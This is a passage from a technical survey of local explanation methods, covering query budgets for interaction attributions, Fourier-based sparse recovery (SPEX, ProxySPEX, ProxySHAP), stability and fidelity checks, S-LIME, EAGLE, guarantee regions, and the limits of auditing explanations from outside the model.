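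Measuring an interaction near x requires the model's output after removing each subset of the features involved. Many interactions share these outputs, so measuring all interactions up to a chosen size takes one query for each set of features up to that size. For 100 features, that is 5,051 queries for all pairs and 166,751 for all triples, compared with 101 for leave-one-out, which doesn't measure interactions. With d features, the number of queries grows roughly as d^m for interactions of m features, and covering every size takes all 2^d masks.

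Regression on random masks has the same problem. A surrogate with a coefficient for every pair has 5,051 coefficients at d = 100, and least squares needs at least that many queries. Grouping the features into ten sentences would leave only 45 pairs. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, a 2026 paper on interactions in language models, also notes that a few important input variables are often enough to study how interactions are distributed.

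An explainer that keeps all the features has to assume that only a few interactions matter and find those few without testing the rest. This extends the idea behind sparse recovery of effects from single features to sets of features.

### The model's response as a sum of Fourier terms

Any function of d zeros and ones can be written as a sum with one term for each subset T of the features:

f(z) = Σ_T F(T) · (−1)^(number of features in T that z keeps).

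The size of each term is fixed, and its sign flips whenever a feature in T appears or disappears. The coefficient F(T) is the average, over all masks, of the output multiplied by that sign. There are 2^d coefficients, as many as there are masks, so the formula holds for any model. Ideally, nearly all of them are close to zero.

For both versions of the spam filter, only six differ from zero:

| Set T | F(T), OR | F(T), AND |
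|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0.625 | 0.475 |
| {1} | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| {2} | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| {3} | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| {4} | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| {3, 4} | −0.075 | 0.075 |

The other 1,048,570 coefficients are exactly zero. Apart from the constant, the two filters differ only in the sign of the pair's coefficient.

Kang, Butler and colleagues based Spectral Explainer (SPEX) on this representation in *SPEX* (2025), which also lists formulas for converting the coefficients into other scores. Multiplying F({j}) by −2 gives the coefficient of feature j at p = 0.5. The Shapley value of feature j is −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over all sets T of odd size that contain j. Pairs have even size, so they drop out, which is why the Shapley value cannot distinguish OR from AND. Multiplying F({3, 4}) by 4 gives −0.3 or +0.3, the same interaction that the four queries gave.

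The model can also be written as a sum of products such as z₃z₄, but Kang and colleagues report that an earlier method of this kind failed in practice because it amplified noise. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) explains that the coefficient of a product of m features is computed by adding and subtracting 2^m outputs, so the variance of its noise is 2^m times that of one output. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so small errors in the outputs cause only small errors in the coefficient.

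### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX assumes that few coefficients are large and that these involve few features, usually no more than five. It chooses masks that add the coefficients together in a known pattern, then works out which ones went into each total. A small version for the OR filter goes as follows:

1. Give each word a three-bit code. Suppose that words 1 to 4 get 001, 010, 100 and 111.
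2. Make one mask for each of the eight three-bit numbers. The mask keeps a word if its code and the number have a 1 in the same position an odd number of times. The mask for 001, for example, keeps words 1 and 4 but not 2 and 3.
3. Query the eight masks and take the Fourier transform of the outputs. This gives eight totals, each labelled with three bits. The coefficient of a set goes into the total whose label is the XOR of its words' codes, meaning that two equal bits give 0 and two different bits give 1. For {3, 4}, 100 XOR 111 is 011.
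4. Query the eight masks again with word 1 switched from kept to removed, or the reverse, in each of them. Every coefficient whose set contains word 1 changes sign. Do the same for each of the other words.

With these codes, the six non-zero coefficients go into six different totals. But 131,072 of the possible sets share each label, so after step 3 the total of −0.075 at 011 could come from any one or more of the sets with that label. In step 4, this total changes sign when word 3 or word 4 is switched and stays the same for all the other words, so it belongs to {3, 4}. The procedure takes 8 × 21 = 168 queries, compared with about a million for trying every mask.

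With 1,000 features, switching each one separately would mean repeating the masks 1,000 times. SPEX instead switches groups of features, which it takes from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications. For d features, about 5·log₂(d) groups are enough to identify any set of up to five features from its pattern of sign changes, so 1,000 features need around 50 groups. If the set has fewer than five features, the spare capacity helps correct errors caused by the many small coefficients in the same total.

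Random codes sometimes put two large coefficients into the same total. If {1} and {3, 4} shared a total, it would be −0.275, and switching word 1 would change it to +0.125. A total with only one large coefficient would change sign but not size, so the change in size reveals the overlap. SPEX therefore uses three sets of codes, each with 256 totals. Once it has identified a coefficient with one set, it subtracts that coefficient from the corresponding totals in the others. This may leave another coefficient alone in its total, and SPEX repeats the process until it finds no new coefficients.

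At these settings, SPEX makes 21,504 queries for inputs with 12 to 36 features, 31,488 for 93 to 215, and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992. The number of queries is large even for short inputs, but it only doubles as the number of features grows from 20 to over 1,000. SPEX fixes all the masks in advance, so the queries can run in parallel.

Nearly all of these masks remove about half of the features, so SPEX recovers interactions without using sparse perturbations. Its explanation is sparse only in the number of terms. Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis to later work. They had to change an existing algorithm considerably because the original failed on every problem they tried.

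### How well does SPEX reproduce a model?

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. A small language model, DistilBERT, rated the sentiment of 160 film reviews, with words as the features. A Llama model with three billion parameters answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, with sentences as the features, and 100 from DROP, with words as the features. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic based on a paragraph. For both sets of questions, the output measured how likely the model was to repeat its original answer after some of the text was removed.

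They measured R² on 10,000 fresh random masks per input. Besides LIME, the baselines included Faith-Banzhaf, a regression with a coefficient for every set of features up to a chosen size:

| Task | Features | Queries | SPEX | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 16–31 | 22,000 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Reviews | 64–127 | 28,000–31,000 | 0.87 | 0.66 | too slow |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
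| DROP | 32–63 | 22,000–28,000 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.46 | too slow |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 22,000 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |

With few features, the exhaustive regression does about as well as SPEX, but SPEX still runs when there are too many sets to list. The results support the claim that it scales to about 1,000 features, though its lead over LIME on reviews shrinks from 0.22 to 0.12 as the reviews get longer. For the longest reviews, the surrogate has only 82 terms on average, so most words get no score.

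Kang and colleagues also report an R² of 1.00 for reviews with 8 to 15 words. This doesn't really test sparse recovery, because with fewer than 15 features the budget exceeds the number of possible masks.

SHAP's R² was often negative, falling to −17 for the longest reviews. Its Shapley values may still have been accurate, because a linear function can predict the outputs for half-empty inputs very badly even when its coefficients are the exact Shapley values.

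SPEX's results on HotpotQA can also be compared with the sentences that human annotators marked. The sets of sentences that SPEX ranked highest contained a larger share of marked sentences than those of two exhaustive methods, regardless of the number of queries. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-sentence interaction was among exactly the three sentences that the annotators had marked. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked a flat list of items, which doesn't show how the items combine. The review also notes that the tests cover only a handful of datasets.

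A case study on a modified trolley problem illustrates what interactions add. The trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which fits the suspicion that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

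The small Llama model did about as badly. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence of its prompt, which says that pulling the lever might cause strain. That is a reason not to pull the lever, so the sentence should have helped the model. Yet deleting it raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. This result supports the SPEX scores better than a plausible story about the words would, although it concerns single-word scores rather than an interaction.

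### ProxySPEX fits trees first

Tens of thousands of queries are too many for a large language model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a set of features has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. The spam filter fits this pattern, since {3, 4}, {3} and {4} all have non-zero coefficients.

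To check the assumption, they ran SPEX on 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-caption task until R² exceeded 0.9. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one feature at a time from its set and checked whether the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, this was true in more than 80% of cases. The result clearly supports the assumption, but only for two tasks.

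ProxySPEX queries the model on uniformly random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are a sum of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The method then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, keeps the largest, and may refit them to the original outputs. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

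Converting trees to coefficients needs no further queries. Suppose a tree first checks word 3 and returns 0.3 if it is present. Otherwise it checks word 4 and returns 0.3 if that is present and 0 if not. At each split, half the sum of the two branches goes to sets without the word being checked, and half the difference (absent minus present) goes to sets with it. The lower split therefore gives 0.15 for the empty set and −0.15 for {4}. Combining these with the 0.3 from the other branch gives 0.225 for the empty set and −0.075 for each of {3}, {4} and {3, 4}, which is the OR term's share of the coefficients.

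Trees suit hierarchical interactions because they are built one split at a time. If word 3 has some effect on its own, a tree can split on it first, then split on word 4 only in the branch where word 4 matters. If the output depended only on whether exactly one of the two words was present, neither word would have any average effect on random masks, so splitting on either one first would not improve the fit. Butler and colleagues confirm this weakness in a simulation where boosted trees performed poorly on interactions within ten random sets of five features, with no smaller interactions present.

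The experiments compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and the lasso on four tasks. The inputs were reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, and photographs with captions, with 60 to 85 image patches and words. The budget was 2 to 8 times d·log₂(d) queries, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for d = 100 features.

ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than the lasso's on average. On the reviews and captioned photographs, it matched SPEX with roughly a tenth of the queries. It was only about three times faster on the reviews and five times faster on the photographs, because fitting the trees also takes time.

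In the original SPEX paper, Kang and colleagues say that SPEX often beats linear models even with few samples. But in the later experiments, SPEX was competitive with the lasso only at the largest budgets, and even then it identified more influential features than the lasso only on the reviews.

Interactions also change which features to remove to alter the output the most. If we delete three words from the spam email, ranking by the scores at p = 0.5 selects words 1 and 2 plus either word 3 or word 4, which lowers the output by 0.6. Deleting words 1, 3 and 4 instead lowers it by 0.7. Butler and colleagues search for such combinations with an integer program, and report that removing the features they find changes the output over 20% more than removing those the lasso selects.

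### A successor in 2026

ProxySPEX's coefficients describe its trees, so any error in the trees stays in the explanation. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ProxySHAP, which also fits boosted trees but calculates Shapley or Banzhaf interactions directly, without Fourier coefficients. The Fourier calculation can take time proportional to 4 to the power of the tree's depth. According to Thies and colleagues, this forces ProxySPEX to discard terms, which makes it less accurate.

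ProxySHAP can then use the same queries to estimate the interactions in the difference between the model and the trees, and add them as a correction. For interactions among up to k features, the bound on the correction's variance grows like d^(k−1)/n. With d = 100 features, this is 100/n for pairs but 10,000/n for triples, so the correction can easily add more error through noise than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when n is much larger than d^(k−1).

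Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP reportedly had lower errors than ProxySPEX at small budgets and lower errors than an exhaustive regression method at large ones. Many of the models explained on tabular data were boosted trees, which could favour a method that fits trees, but ProxySHAP also did better on other kinds of model, including image and language networks. Beyond 25 features, exact interactions are available for comparison only in special cases, such as tree models and artificial functions, so the evidence for large inputs is narrower than one would expect from 54 datasets.

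### When few terms are not enough

Several recent studies find that few interactions matter. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) applied SPEX to protein models with a budget of 100,000 and found that relatively few coefficients, mostly for small sets of features, reproduced the outputs well. It searched only sets of at most five features, so it could not have found larger ones.

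Other studies describe language models with AND and OR terms. According to *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), an input usually has 50 to 150 important terms, and the OR terms capture redundant evidence. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the top 3% to 5% of terms closely match a model's output on every possible masked input. Checking every masked input is feasible only with few features, and the percentage does not carry over to longer inputs, because 3% of the possible sets is about 31 terms with 10 features but more than 31,000 with 20.

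*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) found sparse interactions in image, language and 3D-shape models, and the sparsity changed little as the models grew. Its theory links sparsity to an average output that changes steadily and smoothly as the mask keeps more features. The 2023 paper on symbolic concepts describes exceptions, including noisy outputs and OR relations among many features. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the model isn't sparse. On HotpotQA and DROP, SPEX left between a third and a half of the variation unexplained for inputs with more than 15 features. The unexplained part could be many small coefficients or larger ones that SPEX missed.

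A model can also be simple in AND terms but not in Fourier terms. Suppose words 5 to 14 form a slogan, and the spam filter adds 0.5 to its output when all ten are present. This is one AND term, but it spreads over 1,024 Fourier coefficients, none larger than 0.0005. Only one random mask in 1,024 keeps the whole slogan, so a surrogate that ignored the AND term would still have an R² of 0.996 on random masks, but its prediction at x would be wrong by almost 0.5.

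Leave-one-out would find the slogan, because removing any of its ten words lowers the output by 0.5. Sparse masks reveal features that must all be present to have their effect, while features that can replace one another show up under dense masks. For 100 features, leave-one-out adds only 101 queries to a ProxySPEX run of several thousand.

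## How can one tell that the sample was large enough?

An explainer returns a full set of scores whether it made fifty queries or fifty thousand. Theoretical guarantees are usually too conservative for choosing the number of queries, and the number needed depends on the model. It is therefore more practical to test the explanation after computing it, using four checks that catch most problems.

### Four checks

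The simplest check is to run the explainer again with new seeds. The spread of a coefficient across runs estimates its standard error, and the Jaccard index measures how much the top features overlap between runs. Ten runs take ten times as many queries, but the user can pool them into one explanation with a larger sample. Agreement between runs shows only that sampling noise is small. GLIME's near-perfect stability at a narrow kernel width, for instance, probably came from samples that were almost all identical.

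Doubling the number of samples can reveal errors that are the same in every run. LIME's ridge penalty causes such an error when the weights are small. With 1,000 samples of weight 0.001 each, every run gives word 1 of the spam filter a score of about 0.08 instead of 0.4. With 2,000 samples the score rises to 0.13, so it hasn't settled. If the user keeps the old samples and adds as many new ones, noise alone typically moves a coefficient by about 0.7 of its original standard error. A much larger shift suggests a bias that depends on the number of samples.

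The third check is to query the model on fresh samples and measure how well the surrogate predicts the outputs. These samples have to come from the neighbourhood that the explanation describes, because a surrogate that is accurate in one neighbourhood may be inaccurate in another. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad, all approximate the model locally and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error.

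Comparing the error on fresh samples with the error on the samples used for fitting helps to separate a small sample from an unsuitable surrogate. For the spam filter with masks that keep half the words, a rough calculation gives these values of R² for unweighted least squares:

| Queries | R² on the fitted samples | R² on fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 0.92 | 0.92 |

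The gap at 40 queries means the sample is too small for accurate predictions, although the ranking is usually right by then. The last 0.08 comes from the OR term, which no linear surrogate can match, so more queries would not reduce it.

The last check is to compare the surrogate with a constant prediction. R² includes this comparison, but other measures don't. If a model rejects 97% of the changed loan applications, a surrogate that agrees with it 97% of the time may be no better than one that always predicts "reject".

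An explanation can stay stable under new seeds and a doubled budget and still be wrong. Suppose the spam filter's last term is 0.3 when exactly one of words 3 and 4 is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either word from the full email raises the output by 0.3. But over random masks, the effects of removing each word cancel, so both scores converge to zero for every seed. The problem is visible in R² on fresh samples, which cannot rise above about 0.69.

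| Problem | New seeds | Double budget | Fresh samples | Constant surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | detects | usually detects | detects | may detect |
| Penalty too strong for the weights | misses | detects | detects | may detect |
| Effects that cancel on average | misses | misses | detects | misses |
| Same output for every sample | misses | misses | misses | detects |

The last row covers random noise that never crosses a nearby decision boundary.

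All four checks can miss a rare but important effect, such as the ten-word slogan's, because it hardly changes R² on random masks. It is therefore worth also comparing the surrogate with the model at x, which normally takes no extra query, and adding a leave-one-out run.

### A stopping test for LIME

The check with new seeds can be built into the explainer. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) first measured how unstable ordinary LIME is on breast cancer data with 30 features. They trained a random forest and explained the same prediction 100 times, each time using 1,000 samples and selecting five features with the lasso. LIME selected only three features consistently, and even their order varied.

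The lasso adds features one at a time. At each step it picks the feature most strongly correlated with the part of the output that the current fit leaves unexplained. If two candidates are close, another sample might reverse their order. S-LIME compares the top two candidates and accepts the leader only if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z · √(2v/n).

Here ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ are the two estimated correlations, v is the variance that a single sample contributes to their difference, and Z sets the confidence level (1.645 for 95%). The factor of 2 allows for noise in both the current sample and a future repetition.

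If the gap is too small, S-LIME estimates how many samples would make it significant, then starts again with that number. For example, a gap of √(2v/n) gives a test statistic of 1, but significance requires 1.645, so S-LIME multiplies the sample size by 1.645², or about 2.7. Half that gap would require about 11 times as many samples. Two equally important features would keep the procedure running forever, so the user sets an upper limit.

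Zhou and colleagues compared LIME and S-LIME over 20 runs each. Besides the cancer data, they used a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 points in time, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. The table gives the average Jaccard index for one patient from each dataset:

| Features in the list | Cancer, LIME | Cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
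| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

LIME used 1,000 samples throughout, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 on the cancer data and 100,000 on the sepsis data. The results show that more samples make the selection stable, but not that the stopping test does better than giving LIME a larger fixed number of samples. The test does save the user from guessing that number.

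A further experiment happens to show why stability isn't enough. Zhou and colleagues explained a known formula, 10·sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.05)² + 5.2x₄ + 5x₅, at a point with x₁ = 0.51, x₂ = 0.49 and the rest at 0.5. S-LIME selected the same features on every run. They state that x₁ should come before x₂, but the slopes at this point are 10.9 for x₁ and 11.3 for x₂, so x₂ should come first. Their stability scores could not detect this mistake, because they measure only whether the runs agree. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear surrogate with a few features may not suit a recurrent network at all.

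### Choosing the next query

Another way to save queries is to choose each one for the information it adds. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, do this with a method called EAGLE. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which returns a range of plausible values for each score. The matrix V describes how uncertain the scores are after the queries so far. For each candidate perturbation z, EAGLE calculates

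π(z) · zᵀVz,

where π(z) is the usual weight for closeness to x. The second factor is large if z changes features whose scores are still uncertain. Chugh and colleagues prove that the candidate with the highest value gives the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the scores.

For example, suppose nine queries of weight 1 have changed only the first of two features. Under EAGLE's starting assumptions, the uncertainty is then 0.1 for the first feature and 1 for the second. At equal distance from x, a query that changes the second feature is worth ten times as much as one that changes the first. But if the query that changes the second feature is far enough from x that its weight is 0.05, EAGLE chooses another query that changes the first.

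In the experiments, the procedure was:

1. Query 10 random perturbations and fit the regression.
2. Draw 1,000 candidates near x and calculate the value of each.
3. Query the best 10 and fit the regression again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total reaches 500 queries.

EAGLE does not choose its own budget, but a user could stop once the ranges for the scores are narrow enough.

EAGLE chooses perturbations without using the model's outputs, because V in its selection formula depends only on the earlier perturbations and their weights. Given the same series of candidates, it therefore makes the same choices for any model. It spreads the queries efficiently over the features, but it cannot search for a decision boundary.

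The guarantee assumes that the output is exactly linear in the perturbation, plus Gaussian noise. The error in the scores is then at most ν with probability 1 − δ after a number of queries of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / (κν²),

where κ measures how much information an average query adds in the least explored direction. Chugh and colleagues describe this as linear growth in d, but that treats κ as a constant. Their proof limits each perturbation to a length of 1, which means that κ can't exceed 1/d. For a fixed ν on that scale, the bound therefore grows at least as fast as d². It also applies to any set of queries with the same κ, and the proof does not show that EAGLE achieves a larger κ than random sampling.

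A second bound limits the total information gain after t queries to 2d·log(1 + t/d). For 20 features, doubling the queries from 500 to 1,000 raises this limit by only about 21%, so later queries add less and less.

The experiments are more encouraging. They compare the top five features across repeated runs for 50 inputs per dataset. Tilia replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a small decision tree. BayLIME and BayesLIME are earlier Bayesian versions of LIME.

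| Dataset | LIME | EAGLE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.772 | 0.802 | 0.834 (Tilia) |
| German Credit | 0.645 | 0.775 | 0.721 (Tilia) |
| Adult Income | 0.669 | 0.822 | 0.783 (Tilia) |
| Magic | 0.647 | 0.785 | 0.648 (BayLIME) |
| MNIST | 0.733 | 0.861 | 0.765 (BayesLIME) |
| ImageNet | 0.704 | 0.825 | 0.920 (GLIME) |

EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to reduce its uncertainty as much as BayesLIME did with 500. This measure favours EAGLE somewhat, because it is close to what EAGLE maximises. When the measure was whether the scores kept the same signs and ranks, 60 to 240 queries were enough. The main comparisons leave out the surrogate's error on fresh samples, so they test stability rather than fidelity.

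EAGLE takes time to select its queries. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, EAGLE took 8.2 seconds for 500 queries and LIME took 0.11. At LIME's rate, a user could make about 36,000 random queries in 8.2 seconds. EAGLE therefore makes most sense for models that are slow or expensive to run.

### Testing a whole region

An average error does not show where the surrogate is reliable. In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) look for a box around x in which it is. The box has a lower and an upper limit for each feature, such as ages 30 to 45 and incomes 20,000 to 35,000. The surrogate must match the model on at least 99% of the box's volume, with 99% confidence.

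Testing one box takes few samples. If the surrogate were wrong on more than 1% of the box's volume, the probability of finding no error in 459 random samples would be below 1%, whether there are 3 features or 3,000. Finding the largest such box is much harder. Havasi and colleagues prove that in the worst case it takes on the order of C(D, D/2) queries, where D is the number of features. That is 252 for 10 features and about 155 million for 30.

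Sampling the whole space once and drawing the largest box without an error doesn't work in high dimensions. The samples leave huge gaps, and the box expands into gaps where the surrogate is wrong. Havasi and colleagues instead build the box up from single features:

1. Find a range for each feature while the others stay at their values in x.
2. Combine features into larger groups, using the ranges found so far as outer limits.
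3. For each group, sample points within these limits and find a large box that contains no errors.
4. Test the box on new random points. If any of them is an error, add it to the known errors and search again.

The method runs many tests, so it makes later ones stricter to keep the overall confidence at 99%. The hundredth test requires about 1,340 samples without an error instead of 459. The method also assumes that a range that fails for a small group of features will fail for a larger one. If this assumption is false, the result can be smaller than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

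Havasi and colleagues explained random forests on five small datasets. They compared their method with a ball around x and with a greedy method that expands a small box step by step. For linear surrogates, the average results on four of the datasets were:

| Dataset | Features | Volume, greedy box | Volume, new method | Queries, greedy box | Queries, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 10^0.8 | 10^1.4 | 187,000 | 16,000 |
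| Diabetes | 10 | 10^0.4 | 10^4.7 | 498,000 | 52,000 |
| Wine | 13 | 10^3.7 | 10^7.2 | 688,000 | 70,000 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 10^6.2 | 10^20.9 | 1,700,000 | 245,000 |

The volumes exaggerate the difference, because each is a product of many side lengths. For the cancer data, the new boxes have about 5 × 10¹⁴ times the volume, but a typical side is only about three times as long. It spans about five standard deviations of the feature, which is a useful range. A single explanation requires 245,000 queries.

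The method found large boxes in an artificial test too, but they were far from the largest possible. With 30 features, its boxes reached a volume of about 10^23.5, compared with 10^33.6 for the best box with 99% agreement. One reason is that the method accepts a box only if its final test finds no errors, so its boxes usually have about 99.99% agreement.

A box can also expose a misleading explanation. Havasi and colleagues looked at surrogates that gave an important feature a score of zero. The box was usually wide along that feature when the model ignored it, and much narrower when the model used it. But a narrow box doesn't prove that the explanation is bad, because the search sometimes misses a larger box.

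One weakness of the guarantee is that a large box does not show that the feature scores are right. In the comparison of volumes, Havasi and colleagues count the surrogate as correct if it predicts the same class as the model, even when the two scores differ widely. A constant surrogate would therefore pass wherever the model's class stays the same.

The other weakness is that the inputs most like x usually fill very little of a high-dimensional box. Halving every side of a box with 30 features leaves less than a billionth of its volume. The surrogate could be wrong throughout this inner box, which would normally contain those inputs, and still meet the 99% requirement. A user who cares about small changes should also test smaller boxes.

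### Auditing from the outside

These checks require direct access to the model. Rejected job applicants usually have only their own data, the employer's decisions and the explanations they received. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether such people could pool this information to check whether the explanations are faithful.

In their framework, each explanation consists of a region around x and a simple classifier that should match the model there. An explanation is bad if its classifier disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of the people in the region. The auditor must estimate how common bad explanations are from n people drawn at random from the population. The auditor cannot query the model on other inputs.

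One applicant's explanation can be tested only on other applicants who fall into the same region. Locality, λ, is the share of the population in the smallest region. If λ is one in a million, a million applicants will include only about one other person from that region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor needs roughly 1/λ people. With many fewer, there are always some models and explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also give an auditing procedure that succeeds with a number of people proportional to 1/λ, apart from logarithmic factors.

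The regions can shrink exponentially as features are added. In one example, the population lies on three nested spheres that are very close together. The model gives the middle sphere one label and the other two the opposite label. For a person on the outer sphere, any linear explanation in a ball either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the people in the ball or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of features. This upper limit is about one person in 20,000 for 10 features and one in 1.2 billion for 20.

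This example is artificial, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg do not measure λ for real explainers. They argue that λ must be tiny for images, because the linear function behind one image's heatmap would be unlikely to classify other images correctly. That is plausible, but explanations for tables with few columns may be much easier to audit. The framework also leaves out Shapley values, which do not come with a region or a local classifier.

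### Exact explanations can still say little

More queries bring an explanation closer to its exact value, but even the exact value may reveal little about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem by assuming that the explainer makes no sampling errors.

Their definition starts with the set of functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows. Learning f(x) rules out some of these functions, and learning the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if it reduces the Rademacher complexity of the remaining set. This complexity measures how well, on average, the best function in the set can match random labels of +1 or −1 on n random points.

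By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with values between −1 and 1. If a function matches the random labels, we can bend it slightly in a tiny area around x to give it the required gradient there, without changing it at any of the n points. The set of possible functions can therefore match random labels as well as it could before we knew the gradient, and the gradient gives no information about the model's behaviour even a short distance away.

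SHAP values use inputs farther from x, but Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for decision trees of unlimited depth. Explanations become informative under stronger conditions:

- Gradients are informative if the model's slope is limited and cannot change too quickly. A limit on the slope alone is not enough, unless the explanation also guarantees that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of x.
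- SHAP values are informative for trees of limited depth, provided that n is large enough.
- A rule such as "everyone with an income below 20,000 is rejected" is informative even for trees of unlimited depth if it has no exceptions and covers a positive share of the population.

Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing and other high-risk uses unless the developer can show that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable.

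The definition is too strict in one respect. A rule that is right for 99% of the people it covers counts as uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can still match any n labels by placing its exceptions in tiny regions. Yet someone who knows the rule can predict with 99% accuracy the decision for a random person it covers. The definition is also lenient, because any reduction in complexity counts, however small. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation provides.

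### What direct queries can settle

Someone who can query the model can generate inputs in a region and test the surrogate on them, rather than wait for other applicants to fall there, so the 1/λ bound does not apply. A few hundred queries are enough to estimate how often the surrogate is wrong in a neighbourhood they choose, whatever the number of features. If the neighbourhood should reflect real applicants, they also need a way to generate realistic ones.

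Direct queries can answer specific questions exactly. One query shows whether a loan application would succeed with a higher income and everything else unchanged, and 101 queries show the effect of removing each of 100 features alone. These answers need no surrogate and do not depend on a random seed.

Random queries cannot prove that there are no exceptions, since a boundary may lie close to x in a direction that none of the queries cover. Ruling this out requires knowing something about the model, such as how fast its output can change. If x scores 0.9, the approval threshold is 0.5, and the score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, then no input within 0.2 of x can be rejected. For large neural networks, however, the provable limits on this rate of change are often so loose that the safe distance is too small to be useful.
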